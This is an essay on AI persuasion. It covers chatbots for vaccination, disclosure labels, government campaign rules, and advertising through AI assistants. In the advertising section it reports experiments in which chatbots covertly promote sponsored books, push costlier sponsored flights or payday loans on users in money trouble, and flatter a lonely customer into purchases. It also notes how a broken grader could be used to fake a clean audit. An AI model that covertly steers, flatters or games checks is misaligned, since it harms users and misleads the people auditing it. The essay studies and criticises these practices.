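In *A Randomized Trial of Behavioral Nudges Delivered Through Text Messages*, Patel and Rogers studied 74,811 adults who were due to see a doctor at one of two health systems in the north-east. Each received either one of 19 text messages about the flu vaccine or only the usual appointment reminder. The messages raised vaccination by 1.8 percentage points on average. The most effective one, which told patients that a vaccine was "reserved for you", raised it by 3.1 points. The more artful messages, including one with a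 joke that a dog tells a cat, did worse.

Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues (2022), in *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies*, tested 22 text messages against no message in a bigger trial, with 689,693 Walmart pharmacy customers. Without a message, 29.4% got a flu shot at Walmart by the end of the year, according to The Communication Initiative's *A 680,000-person Megastudy of Nudges to Encourage Vaccination in Pharmacies*. The messages added 2.0 percentage points on average, or one more vaccination for every 50 people texted. The most effective message was again a plain one, which told people that they could get a flu shot at Walmart and, three days later, that one was "waiting for you". It added 2.9 points, or 2.7 after the researchers adjusted for the luck that usually helps the best of 22 results. Neither experts nor members of the public had predicted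 that it would do best.

The pharmacy trial counted only vaccinations at Walmart. Some people who were vaccinated there after getting the text might otherwise have gone to their own doctor, so the true gain may be smaller.

"Reserved for you" is also a factual claim. Unless a clinic has set a dose aside, the message gives patients a false reason to feel that the vaccine is already theirs. An agency can avoid this problem by reserving the doses.

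Reminders seem to work better when clinics also change their own procedures. In a trial in Philadelphia and Seattle, researchers texted patients before a visit, showed doctors how their vaccination rates compared with their colleagues', and prepared vaccine orders in advance. ContagionLive (2026) reported that these steps together raised flu vaccination by 5.1 percentage points. Shivan Mehta, the trial's lead author, said in Penn Medicine's *Nudging boosts flu vaccine numbers* (2026) that many nudges aimed only at patients had had limited effect.

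### Why published effects are too large

An agency that relies on academic journals will expect too much from a nudge. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the results of all the trials run by two American "nudge units", teams that use behavioural science to improve government services. They compared 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, with trials published in academic journals. The average nudge raised the share of people who took the intended action by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the government trials.

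Most of the gap comes from which results get published. In the 2020 version of their paper, DellaVigna and Linos reported that the typical group in an academic trial had 484 people, enough to reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. The typical group in a government trial had about 10,000, enough to detect effects of 0.8 points. A small trial's result therefore looks convincing only if the measured effect is large, which sometimes happens by luck. Researchers tend to write up such results and leave the rest unpublished. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that an academic trial with no clear result had only about a one in ten chance of being published. The nudge units kept a record of every trial, regardless of the result.

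In the final version, selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap. Most of the rest arises because academics more often contacted people in person, while governments sent letters and e-mails. People who ran nudges for a living predicted the results of the government trials more accurately. Their median guess was just under 2 points, while forecasters as a whole guessed 4.

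Trials of vaccination chatbots are newer and mostly small, so their results could shrink in the same way once agencies use chatbots widely.

### Chatbots and leaflets

The most encouraging trial of a vaccination chatbot built on a large language model comes from China and concerned the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 2,671 parents of girls, mostly aged 12 to 15, in 180 school classes. They gave parents in a randomly chosen half of the classes two weeks' access to a chatbot. It ran on GPT-4 and answered from a database that public health experts had checked. Parents could talk to an "expert" who gave references or a "nurse" with a warmer manner.

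By the end of the two-week trial, 7.1% of parents with the chatbot had got their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the others. Bookings made up most of that difference. Official records confirmed vaccinations for 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other group, but parents' reports were the only evidence of bookings. Families had to pay for the vaccine, and the version they preferred often had a waiting list of six months or more, so few vaccinations could have been completed during the trial.

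The chatbot made no detectable difference to whether parents were willing to vaccinate, and nearly three-quarters had been willing at the start. But 49% of parents in the chatbot group talked to a health professional about vaccination, compared with 18% of the other parents. The chatbot seems to have helped willing parents act more than it converted unwilling ones, much as the political chatbots got most of their petition signatures from people who already agreed. However, the researchers sent parents a link to the chatbot every four days. These messages also served as reminders, so the trial cannot separate their effect from the chatbot's.

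A harder test is to compare a chatbot with what agencies already use. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada to one of four groups. One group read their government's own material on the HPV vaccine, about 600 words long. Two groups talked to versions of GPT-4o that were instructed to encourage vaccination and were given each parent's main reason for holding back. The last group got nothing. Parents in the first three groups had to read or chat for at least three minutes.

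All three methods made parents say they were more likely to vaccinate. The official material had the largest effect, at 0.53 standard deviations, followed by the chatbot that wrote in its usual style, at 0.48, and one limited to three sentences per message, at 0.33. After 45 days, only the parents who had read the official material were still more willing to vaccinate than those who had received nothing. None of the methods led to a detectable rise in vaccinations, though the trial was too small and too short to rule one out.

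Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the study's senior author, said in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test." The comparison with the leaflet is also imperfect, since few parents at home would spend three minutes on a government web page. However, 11% of the parents assigned to a chatbot began that part of the study and did not finish it, compared with 3% of those assigned to the reading.

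*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* reports a larger trial with a similar result. In October 2025 the researchers recruited 7,368 Americans who had unvaccinated children or no children yet. The main outcome was intention to vaccinate, measured on a 100-point scale, rather than vaccination itself. A conversation with GPT-4 Turbo raised intention to vaccinate a son by 9.7 points, and an official brochure raised it by 8.0. For daughters, the figures were 7.7 and 5.5. Neither difference between the chatbot and the brochure was large enough to rule out chance. The chatbot more often produced changes of over 30 points, but the researchers looked for this pattern only afterwards. An automated check rated 0.4% of the chatbot's claims as medically inaccurate.

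Chatbots showed less of an advantage in these results than in the political experiments, where a conversation changed people's views about 50% more than a short message did. This is probably because the official leaflets already gave parents the main facts about a vaccine that many of them had not thought much about, so the chatbot had few better facts to add.

Intentions can also rise without any change in what people do. *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* reports a trial in which asking people to think of arguments for vaccination raised the share who intended to get vaccinated by 2.7 percentage points. The share who did so rose by half as much, which could have been due to chance. Payments had a larger effect than this exercise.

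The best evidence that a chatbot can raise vaccination rates comes from a much simpler system. In *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) recruited 374 people in Hong Kong aged 65 or over. Their chatbot asked people whether they planned to get a free vaccine against pneumococcal disease, which can cause pneumonia, and showed them a video suited to their answer. Those who were ready to get vaccinated received the addresses and opening hours of nearby hospitals and chose a time and place. The chatbot answered questions by matching keywords to prepared answers.

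A year after the programme ended, 29.4% of this group had been vaccinated, compared with 18.7% of a group whose chatbot sent a standard video and passed questions to staff. Everyone who reported a vaccination sent in a receipt. The comparison was demanding because both groups had a chatbot and regular messages. But with 187 people in each group, the true difference could be from about 2 to 19 percentage points. Another Hong Kong trial, *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, reported flu vaccination rates of about 68% with a chatbot and 2% without one. That is so far from the other results that an agency should wait for somebody to repeat the trial.

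### Telling people about the AI and the nudge

An AI label on a health message can do some harm, though less than one headline figure suggests. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, reports a study in which 1,500 Americans looked at four real social media posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), on subjects such as strep throat and hearing loss. Some posts carried a badge stating that AI had generated or edited them. The researchers knew of no AI involvement in any of the posts, so any difference in responses came from the label.

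The label made the posts seem less credible by 0.18 on a seven-point scale, from a high starting level. Whether it said "generated" or "edited" made no difference. People who saw the label also did slightly worse on an eight-question quiz about the posts. The researchers describe this as knowing 17% less, but they found a 17% fall in the odds of a right answer. People got about 79% of the questions right on average, so that is a fall of roughly three percentage points, or a quarter of a question.

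Hiding the use of AI was riskier than labelling it. After one group had seen all the posts, the researchers told them that news reports had revealed the CDC's undisclosed use of AI. This group rated the CDC's trustworthiness half a point lower than people who had seen the label from the start. The early label did not make the agency seem more open than saying nothing did, but it avoided most of the damage caused by the later revelation.

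Long and colleagues did not test whether the label made people less likely to follow the advice. In the political experiments, labels changed how people saw a message or its source more often than they changed its persuasive effect, and the same may be true here. Long and colleagues' result fits the Chinese experiment in which a warning about AI made true health posts less believable.

Nudges also seem to work when people are told about them. In 2015 George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating which treatments a patient would want if too ill to say. The form had one answer already selected. The researchers told some people about this before they chose and others afterwards, with a chance to change their answers. The preselected answer still influenced both groups. In 2018 Hendrik Bruns and colleagues ran a similar test using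 a suggested contribution to climate protection, which people paid with real money. Explaining the suggestion's purpose, its likely influence, or both did not detectably reduce its effect.

Yet disclosing a political chatbot's intent halved its effect. One reason disclosure weakens defaults less is that they don't depend on people being unaware of them. Keeping the selected answer is still less work, and people may take it as advice. A one-sided argument loses more of its effect when listeners learn that the speaker left things out on purpose.

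The wording probably mattered too. The political card revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal, while Bruns and colleagues told people about a default that served a cause many of them liked. A health agency's position is closer to the second case. A patient who gets a letter about flu jabs already knows what the agency wants and usually has no reason to think it is against her interests. An intent disclosure would tell her little she didn't know, so it should do little to weaken the agency's message. No trial has tested this with a vaccination chatbot, and people who distrust the agency might react more like the voters.

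### Rules for a government's own campaigns

The EU's regulation on political advertising exempts official information that public authorities give the public, unless the message is likely and designed to influence a vote or a law. If a parliament were debating compulsory vaccination, the exemption would not cover a health agency's paid advertisements arguing for the bill. It also should not cover the Hungarian government's advertisements calling its opponents puppets of the West.

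The exemption also frees the agency from the regulation's ban on using health data to profile people. General data protection law is more flexible and lets health authorities use medical records without consent for preventive medicine or public health, provided that a law allows it and protects confidentiality.

EU medicines law is stricter with companies. Under a 2001 directive, a vaccine maker may advertise a prescription vaccine to the public only in a vaccination campaign that the national authorities have approved. That approval is in effect a licence for persuasion, but it has not caused the constitutional trouble that a licence for political arguments would. The state judges whether a medical claim is sound, which is a narrower question than whether a policy such as a road toll is a good idea.

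A health agency's own campaign doesn't need this kind of approval, so most of the checks come afterwards. In the United States, Congress bars agencies from spending money on unauthorised propaganda. Its audit office found in 2004 that the Medicare agency had broken this rule by supplying television stations with ready-made news reports that did not identify their source to viewers. The office can embarrass an agency and inform Congress, but it cannot impose fines.

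Britain's advertising regulator applies its code to government departments as well as companies. In 2007 it ruled against anti-smoking posters that showed smokers with fish hooks through their cheeks, because the pictures could frighten children. It held the Department of Health to the ordinary rule even though few people doubted that smoking was dangerous or that the department meant well.

### Fear in Britain's Covid campaign

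The pandemic tested the claim that good aims justify lighter rules on a much larger scale. On 22 March 2020, the day before Britain's first lockdown, a group of behavioural scientists advising the government wrote that many people did not feel threatened enough. They listed "hard-hitting emotional messaging" for complacent people as one option. Government advertisements in early 2021 showed Covid patients in oxygen masks and challenged people to look the patients in the eyes and say they were keeping to the rules.

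That January, a group of psychologists and therapists complained to the British Psychological Society that the government was using fear and shame on people who had not agreed to it. The society defended the psychologists who had advised ministers. The dispute resumed in 2023, when the *Telegraph* published private messages from the health secretary, Matt Hancock. In December 2020 he had discussed announcing a new variant to "frighten the pants off everyone". Members of the advisory group responded in the *BMJ* that trying to scare people had gone against their advice.

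Hancock's defenders have a reasonable argument. The new variant did spread faster, and people who ignored the rules endangered others as well as themselves. A student was far less likely to die than her grandmother, but she could infect her grandmother. A true message about a serious danger may be alarming, and a calm one can mislead people.

This is a reason to tell people about the danger, but not to choose how frightened they should be and then look for news that would frighten them that much. Someone who hears a risk described accurately can decide how much it matters to her, whereas a picture designed to maximise her fear may leave her with a worse idea of the risk than she had before. The whole country also saw the campaign at about the same time, so nobody can say with much confidence how many infections the fear prevented.

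When the UK government announced a second lockdown in October 2020, it showed a chart projecting that daily Covid-19 deaths could reach as many as 1,500 by early December. It later corrected that upper figure to 1,000. The UK Statistics Authority, an independent watchdog, criticised the government for not promptly publishing the data and assumptions behind such projections. The reasons for the lockdown may have been sound even with the lower figure, but without that information the public could not have known that the original figure was wrong.

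Good aims are also a poor test for a rule because every campaign claims them. The toll committee, for example, believes in cleaner air. In the pandemic, the people who ran the campaign also judged whether its aim justified frightening the public. An emergency may justify sending a message before an outside body has checked it, but it is a weaker reason for having no check at all, especially since false alarms can make people doubt the next true one.

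### The vaccination chatbot

The health agency with 80,000 unvaccinated residents should first ask whether it needs a chatbot. The figures below come from applying the trial results to its mailing list. The last row is based on a guess that one resident in ten uses the chatbot.

| Method | People reached | Gain in percentage points | Extra vaccinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder with the average effect of a government nudge | 80,000 | 1.4 | 1,120 |
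| The best pharmacy text | 80,000 | 2.7 | 2,160 |
| Chatbot with the effect found in Hong Kong | 8,000 | 10.7 | About 860 |

These people have already gone without a flu vaccine this season, so they may be harder to persuade than the people in the trials. The table also leaves out some of the chatbot's uses, such as answering a worried patient's questions at any hour and in their own language. The agency could send everyone a plain reminder and offer the chatbot to those who still have questions.

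The agency would give up little by posting an honest notice on the chatbot's page. The notice could state that the chatbot is an AI, that the agency runs it and hopes visitors will get vaccinated, and that the chatbot will also answer questions about side effects. The agency should also publish the chatbot's full instructions because, unlike the toll committee, it has no opponent who could use them to plan a counter-campaign.

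The rule on accuracy should be at least as strict for a vaccination chatbot as for a political one, because patients have more reason to trust an official medical service. If a healthy woman of 70 asks how dangerous flu is, the chatbot should give the risk for people like her, not the most frightening figure in the database. It should tell her that a dose is reserved for her only if that is true. If she decides against the vaccine, it should accept her decision instead of trying another argument, since the agency can remind her next year.

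The EU's ban on manipulative AI would rarely apply to a flu vaccination campaign, because an unnecessary jab does so little harm. Health laws might apply instead. A chatbot that judged whether the vaccine was safe for a particular patient could count as a medical device, and an outside body might then have to assess it before launch. The nurse who gives the injection must also get the patient's informed consent, which gives the health agency a chance to correct a false impression, a safeguard that voters don't have at the polling station.

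The agency can also find out whether its chatbot works, which a political campaign can't do because ballots are secret. It could send half of the residents a letter with a link to the chatbot and the other half the same letter with a good leaflet, then count the vaccinations in its own records. If about a fifth of the residents got vaccinated, groups of 40,000 would be large enough to detect a difference of 0.8 percentage points. The agency should publish the result even if the leaflet works better.

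## Advertising and selling through AI assistants

A health agency usually wants the same thing as its patients, but a shop's interests can conflict with its customers' because the product that suits a customer best may not earn the shop the most. Companies can now buy ads beside an AI assistant's answers or have the assistant promote products within them. In experiments, promotion within answers was very effective, and a "Sponsored" label reduced its effect only slightly, if at all. Consumer law already bans much of the deception such advertising could involve, but it rarely stops a chatbot from using charm to sell.

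### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, and in August it expanded the pilot to Europe, as MediaPost's *OpenAI Expands Advertising Pilot In 31 European Markets* (2026) reported. By the end of August, ads were generating revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). More than 100,000 advertisers had used the service by 21 October. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* puts the number of countries with ads at 89. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83, but it also reports 63 in September, and adding the 26 new countries makes 89.

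Only adults on ChatGPT's free plan and low-cost Go plan see ads. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the system chooses an ad by its relevance to the conversation and the advertiser's bid. If users leave personalisation on, the system can also use their past chats, saved memories and reactions to earlier ads. Personalised ads were not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model infers what the user wants over several messages and runs the auction.

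The ad appears below the answer, with a label and the advertiser's name. OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot see people's conversations. It does not accept political ads, so the toll committee could not buy one. It also keeps all ads away from conversations about politics, personal health and mental health.

The promise that ads won't influence answers matters more than the label on the ads, and outsiders can partly test whether it is kept. They could ask the same shopping questions from free accounts with ads and paid accounts without them, then count how often the assistant recommends an advertiser's product to each. This test would miss any favouritism that affected both kinds of account.

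In September 2026, OpenAI also began testing Sponsored Agents, which are much closer to the shop's sales assistant. When a user clicks an ad, a labelled conversation opens with an AI that represents the business. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, reports that this conversation is separate from the user's original one. The business sees only the messages the user sends to its agent. The user may still trust the agent more than she should, because she has just received independent advice from ChatGPT in the same app.

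### What rivals do

In May 2025, Google brought ads to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and by December it had expanded the ads to 11 more countries, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026). In February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads and paid product placement.

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to help choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who asks about hiking trails may later see ads for boots. Meta excludes conversations about subjects such as religion, health and politics, and it initially left out the EU, Britain and South Korea. Users elsewhere can opt out only by not using the assistant. Meta's method does not change the assistant's answers, but it is harder to notice than an ad in ChatGPT because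 the ad appears in a different place, perhaps days later.

### Experiments with sponsored answers

The best evidence on promotion inside answers comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, while others talked to one of five leading models. For each search, the software randomly marked a fifth of the results as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

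| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

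The detection score is the average share of people's correct guesses about which books the system had promoted, with a zero for anyone who noticed nothing. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The conversation therefore made little difference until the chatbot was told to sell.

Chatbots promoted the sponsored books partly by describing rival titles flatly and adding caveats to them. They also wrote on average 67 more words about each sponsored book. Conversations with more of these caveats and flat descriptions were more likely to end with the user choosing a sponsored book, though this is only a correlation. An accuracy check would miss most of this bias because the chatbots rarely invented facts, just as it would miss the toll chatbot's failure to mention commuters.

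Sponsored choices were 5.7 percentage points lower with the label, a difference that could be due to chance. Going by the standard errors Salvi and colleagues report, the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase. Even a 12-point reduction would have left more than two-thirds of the chatbot's effect in place. The comparison is also less reliable than one within a single experiment, because the labelled group was recruited about three weeks after the unlabelled one.

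This result is weaker than that of the British political experiment, where disclosing a chatbot's intent halved its effect. One possible reason is that shoppers already expect somebody to be selling. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research on Facebook posts in which disclosure added little when the persuasive purpose was obvious. The political card also revealed the chatbot's aim and instructions, while a "Sponsored" label reveals only that somebody paid. Readers with no strong preference also lose little by choosing a promoted novel that sounds good.

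The researchers found no sign that people valued the promoted books less. When offered a dollar instead of their book, between 30% and 39% of people kept the book, with no clear difference between groups. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of people in the groups with a promoting chatbot switched to the dollar. Persuasion moved sales from one title to another without increasing total sales. However, the results may differ for products more expensive than a cheap book, and one short session cannot show whether customers would learn to distrust the assistant.

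Other studies confirm that people often miss ads in answers. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot that either showed no ads or worked personalised ones into its answers. Even when there was a disclosure, 49% noticed no ads. People rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, but trusted the chatbot less when it disclosed them. Very few clicked on the disclosure, and several asked the chatbot about the ads instead. A useful rule would therefore require an assistant to answer truthfully when someone asks whether a recommendation is paid for. By default, ChatGPT cannot see the ads below its answers, so it could not do this for them unless the user shared the ad with it.

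Separating ads from answers suits users better than advertisers. For *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 18,576 judgments on where an ad should go in the same answer. People tended to prefer versions with less visible ads, and labelling the ad shifted their preference towards placing it later in the answer. OpenAI puts its ads roughly at the end, but an advertiser who wants attention would prefer an earlier position.

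### When the sponsored choice costs more

A promoted flight may cost more than the alternatives, unlike a promoted book, which costs about the same as any other. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as travel assistants for a website with sponsoring airlines. Most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Maier and colleagues repeated the test on ten open models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the alternative cost $500 to $700. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time, and the OpenAI models did so 53% of the time.

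When the simulated customer asked for a neutral comparison table first, the rates fell to 1% and zero, because the models had both prices and would show them if asked. This doesn't help a customer who doesn't know to ask, so a rule could require shops to show such a table before any recommendation.

The table would not help with harmful products. In another test, the assistant had instructions to promote payday lenders, which offer small, very expensive loans, and the user described money trouble. The OpenAI models mentioned a lender or a payday loan in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted these mentions with a keyword search, which would also count warnings against such loans. They checked 30 replies and concluded that such warnings were rare, but 30 is too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent. Even so, the result is alarming, and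 showing customers better prices elsewhere would not solve the problem, because they may not need a loan at all.

The repeat test at first seemed to show that models recommended the sponsored flight only 4.7% of the time. That figure was wrong because the model grading the answers had run out of space before giving its verdict, and the software recorded each failure as "unclear". A company could deliberately introduce the same error to get a clean audit.

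### The law on selling

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. If OpenAI let advertisers shape ChatGPT's answers after promising not to, it would probably violate this ban.

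Under American law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The FTC's policy is that a small harm to many people can count as substantial injury. American law could therefore apply more easily than the EU's ban on manipulative AI to a shop that takes a little from each of many customers.

The FTC's Endorsement Guides apply the ban on deception to recommendations. A person who recommends a product must clearly disclose any connection to the seller that customers would not expect and that could affect their trust in the recommendation. In 2023 the FTC extended its definition of an endorser to anything that appears to be a person, including computer-generated influencers.

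Penalties are weak because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, only for breaking an order or a more specific rule. A rule in force since October 2024 bans fake customer reviews, including AI-written ones, and fines can exceed $50,000 per violation, so the shop could lose more money if Emma invented a satisfied customer than if she hid a commission.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive selling if they are likely to change the average consumer's decision about a purchase. It also lists practices that are always banned, so an authority doesn't need to measure anyone's reaction to them. These include search results that do not clearly disclose paid placement and false claims that an offer is about to end.

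New York has a more specific rule for ads with AI-generated people. Since June 2026, anyone who makes an ad that they know contains a "synthetic performer" must disclose this conspicuously. The term covers realistic figures who do not resemble any identifiable performer. Audio-only ads are exempt. The fine is $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for each one after that, which is trivial for a large advertiser. The law does not apply to Emma while she is only text in a chat window, but it would if the shop gave her a face and put her in a video ad.

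### Three sales by Emma

Suppose a manufacturer pays the shop €30 whenever Emma persuades someone to buy its washing machine. Emma tells a customer that this machine is the best one for her without mentioning the payment. This is probably unlawful in both the US and the EU. American customers may expect a shop to earn a profit, but not a manufacturer to pay for the shop's advice. In the EU, the shop has failed to disclose a commercial purpose that customers could not infer. The EU ban on hidden paid placement in search results may also apply, because EU law defines ranking broadly enough to include the order in which a chatbot presents products.

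Emma's original instruction, to favour the higher-margin machine when two are equally suitable, is harder to challenge because nobody outside the shop pays for the recommendation. No specific rule requires the shop to disclose this preference. She would break the law if she claimed to be impartial or falsely called the other machine unreliable.

**A personal discount.** Emma sees that a customer has spent ten minutes looking at the price of a €600 dishwasher and offers her a price of €540. Another customer, who bought without hesitating, paid the full price. EU law allows this but requires the shop to tell customers when software has personalised a price. The shop need not reveal which data it used or what others paid. New York has required a similar notice since November 2025. The requirement took effect after a federal judge dismissed a retailers' lawsuit against it, applying the lenient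 constitutional test for factual notices in commerce. No US federal law requires such a notice. If Emma falsely added that the price was good only for the next hour, that would be illegal in both the EU and the United States.

The notice may help customers less than it seems to. The second customer learns from it that the shop may have charged her more than somebody else, but she can't compare the prices. The personal discount also isn't always bad, since it may let someone buy a dishwasher they couldn't otherwise afford.

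In the third case, a widower chats with Emma every evening. She praises his taste, tells him she has been looking forward to their talk, and sells him a third coffee machine without saying anything false about it.

Flattery by AI sales assistants mostly escapes the law. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats selling as aggressive if the trader knowingly exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgment. That might apply if an assistant used the recent death of a customer's wife to sell to him, but ordinary loneliness probably wouldn't qualify. The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people doesn't cover loneliness either, and it requires significant harm, which buying an unneeded coffee machine would hardly be. In the United States, the FTC might call it deceptive for software to claim that it looks forward to a conversation, but would have to show that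 the claim affected the purchase. New York's law on AI companions exempts chatbots that businesses use solely for customer service.

Labelling an assistant as AI would not protect users much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot. A plain AI label had no detectable effect. Warnings about the flattery, or about its effects on people, slightly reduced trust in the chatbot, but not people's feeling that it understood and cared for them. The warnings also had little effect on the chatbot's influence.

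Whether a friendly tone increases sales is less certain. *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025) reports a field experiment with 282 users of an American travel-planning service. Users of an enthusiastic chatbot wrote longer messages. They also bought more subscriptions than users of a chatbot with no instructions about tone, but so did users of a chatbot told to be neutral and expressionless. Enthusiasm may therefore not have been the reason for the extra sales.

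| | Paid recommendation | Personal discount | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC rules | Disclose the payment | Allowed if the offer is genuine | Rarely apply |
| EU consumer law | Disclose the payment | Disclose that software personalised the price | Applies only in serious cases |
| New York's special rules | None | Disclose the use of personal data | None |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Rarely applies | Rarely applies | Rarely applies |

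In the EU, the widower's best protection is the right to return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, which applies whatever Emma said to him. Americans have no such general right. A company could also choose to protect him. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's safeguards help keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable conversations. A shop could similarly tell its assistant to stop selling when a customer seems to want companionship, though it would lose sales.

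### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission plans to close some of these gaps with a Digital Fairness Act. Its 2024 review of consumer law estimated that unfair practices online cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. The Commission held a public consultation from July to October 2025, and its work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The plan covers manipulative website design, addictive features, influencer marketing, subscriptions that are hard to cancel, and personalised selling that exploits people's weaknesses.

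The last of these could cover the widower's case if the law included temporary states such as loneliness or grief and did not require significant harm. A narrow rule would be easier to enforce than a general ban on exploiting emotions. It could, for example, forbid a sales assistant from claiming feelings for a customer or using signs of distress to decide what to offer. The European Parliament and national governments must agree on any proposal, so it is unlikely to bind shops for several years.

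### Why the rules for selling are stricter

Governments can restrict false claims about products much more easily than false claims about politics. In the United States, misleading advertising has no constitutional protection, while at least one federal appeals court protects false claims about ballot questions. When the Supreme Court extended free speech protection to price advertising in 1976, it gave two reasons for protecting it less than political speech. Sellers can check the facts about their own products, and the profit motive makes strict rules unlikely to deter them from advertising. A third reason, at least as strong, is that governments have much more to gain from censoring their opponents than from censoring product advertisements.

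There is also a good case that commercial persuasion does less damage than political persuasion. A customer who buys a bad fridge can return it, sue or warn others, and most of the harm falls on her. Voters can't take back their votes, which affect everybody. Shops also depend on repeat customers, which gives them some reason to be honest.

People shop far more often than they vote, and an expensive loan can do a poor family more harm than any single vote. Commercial persuasion therefore deserves strict rules in its own right. Political persuasion has lighter rules more as a precaution against government abuse than because it is safe.

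Commercial and political persuasion are also hard to keep apart. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* asks whether an assistant might one day slant its political answers towards a party that had paid its maker. OpenAI refuses political ads, but it could change that policy. Even under the policy, the company that hopes to run the toll gates might try to advertise its traffic technology to people asking ChatGPT about their commute. In the EU, the ad would count as political if it was likely and designed to influence the referendum. Under American consumer law, the main question would be whether the ad's claims about the technology were true.
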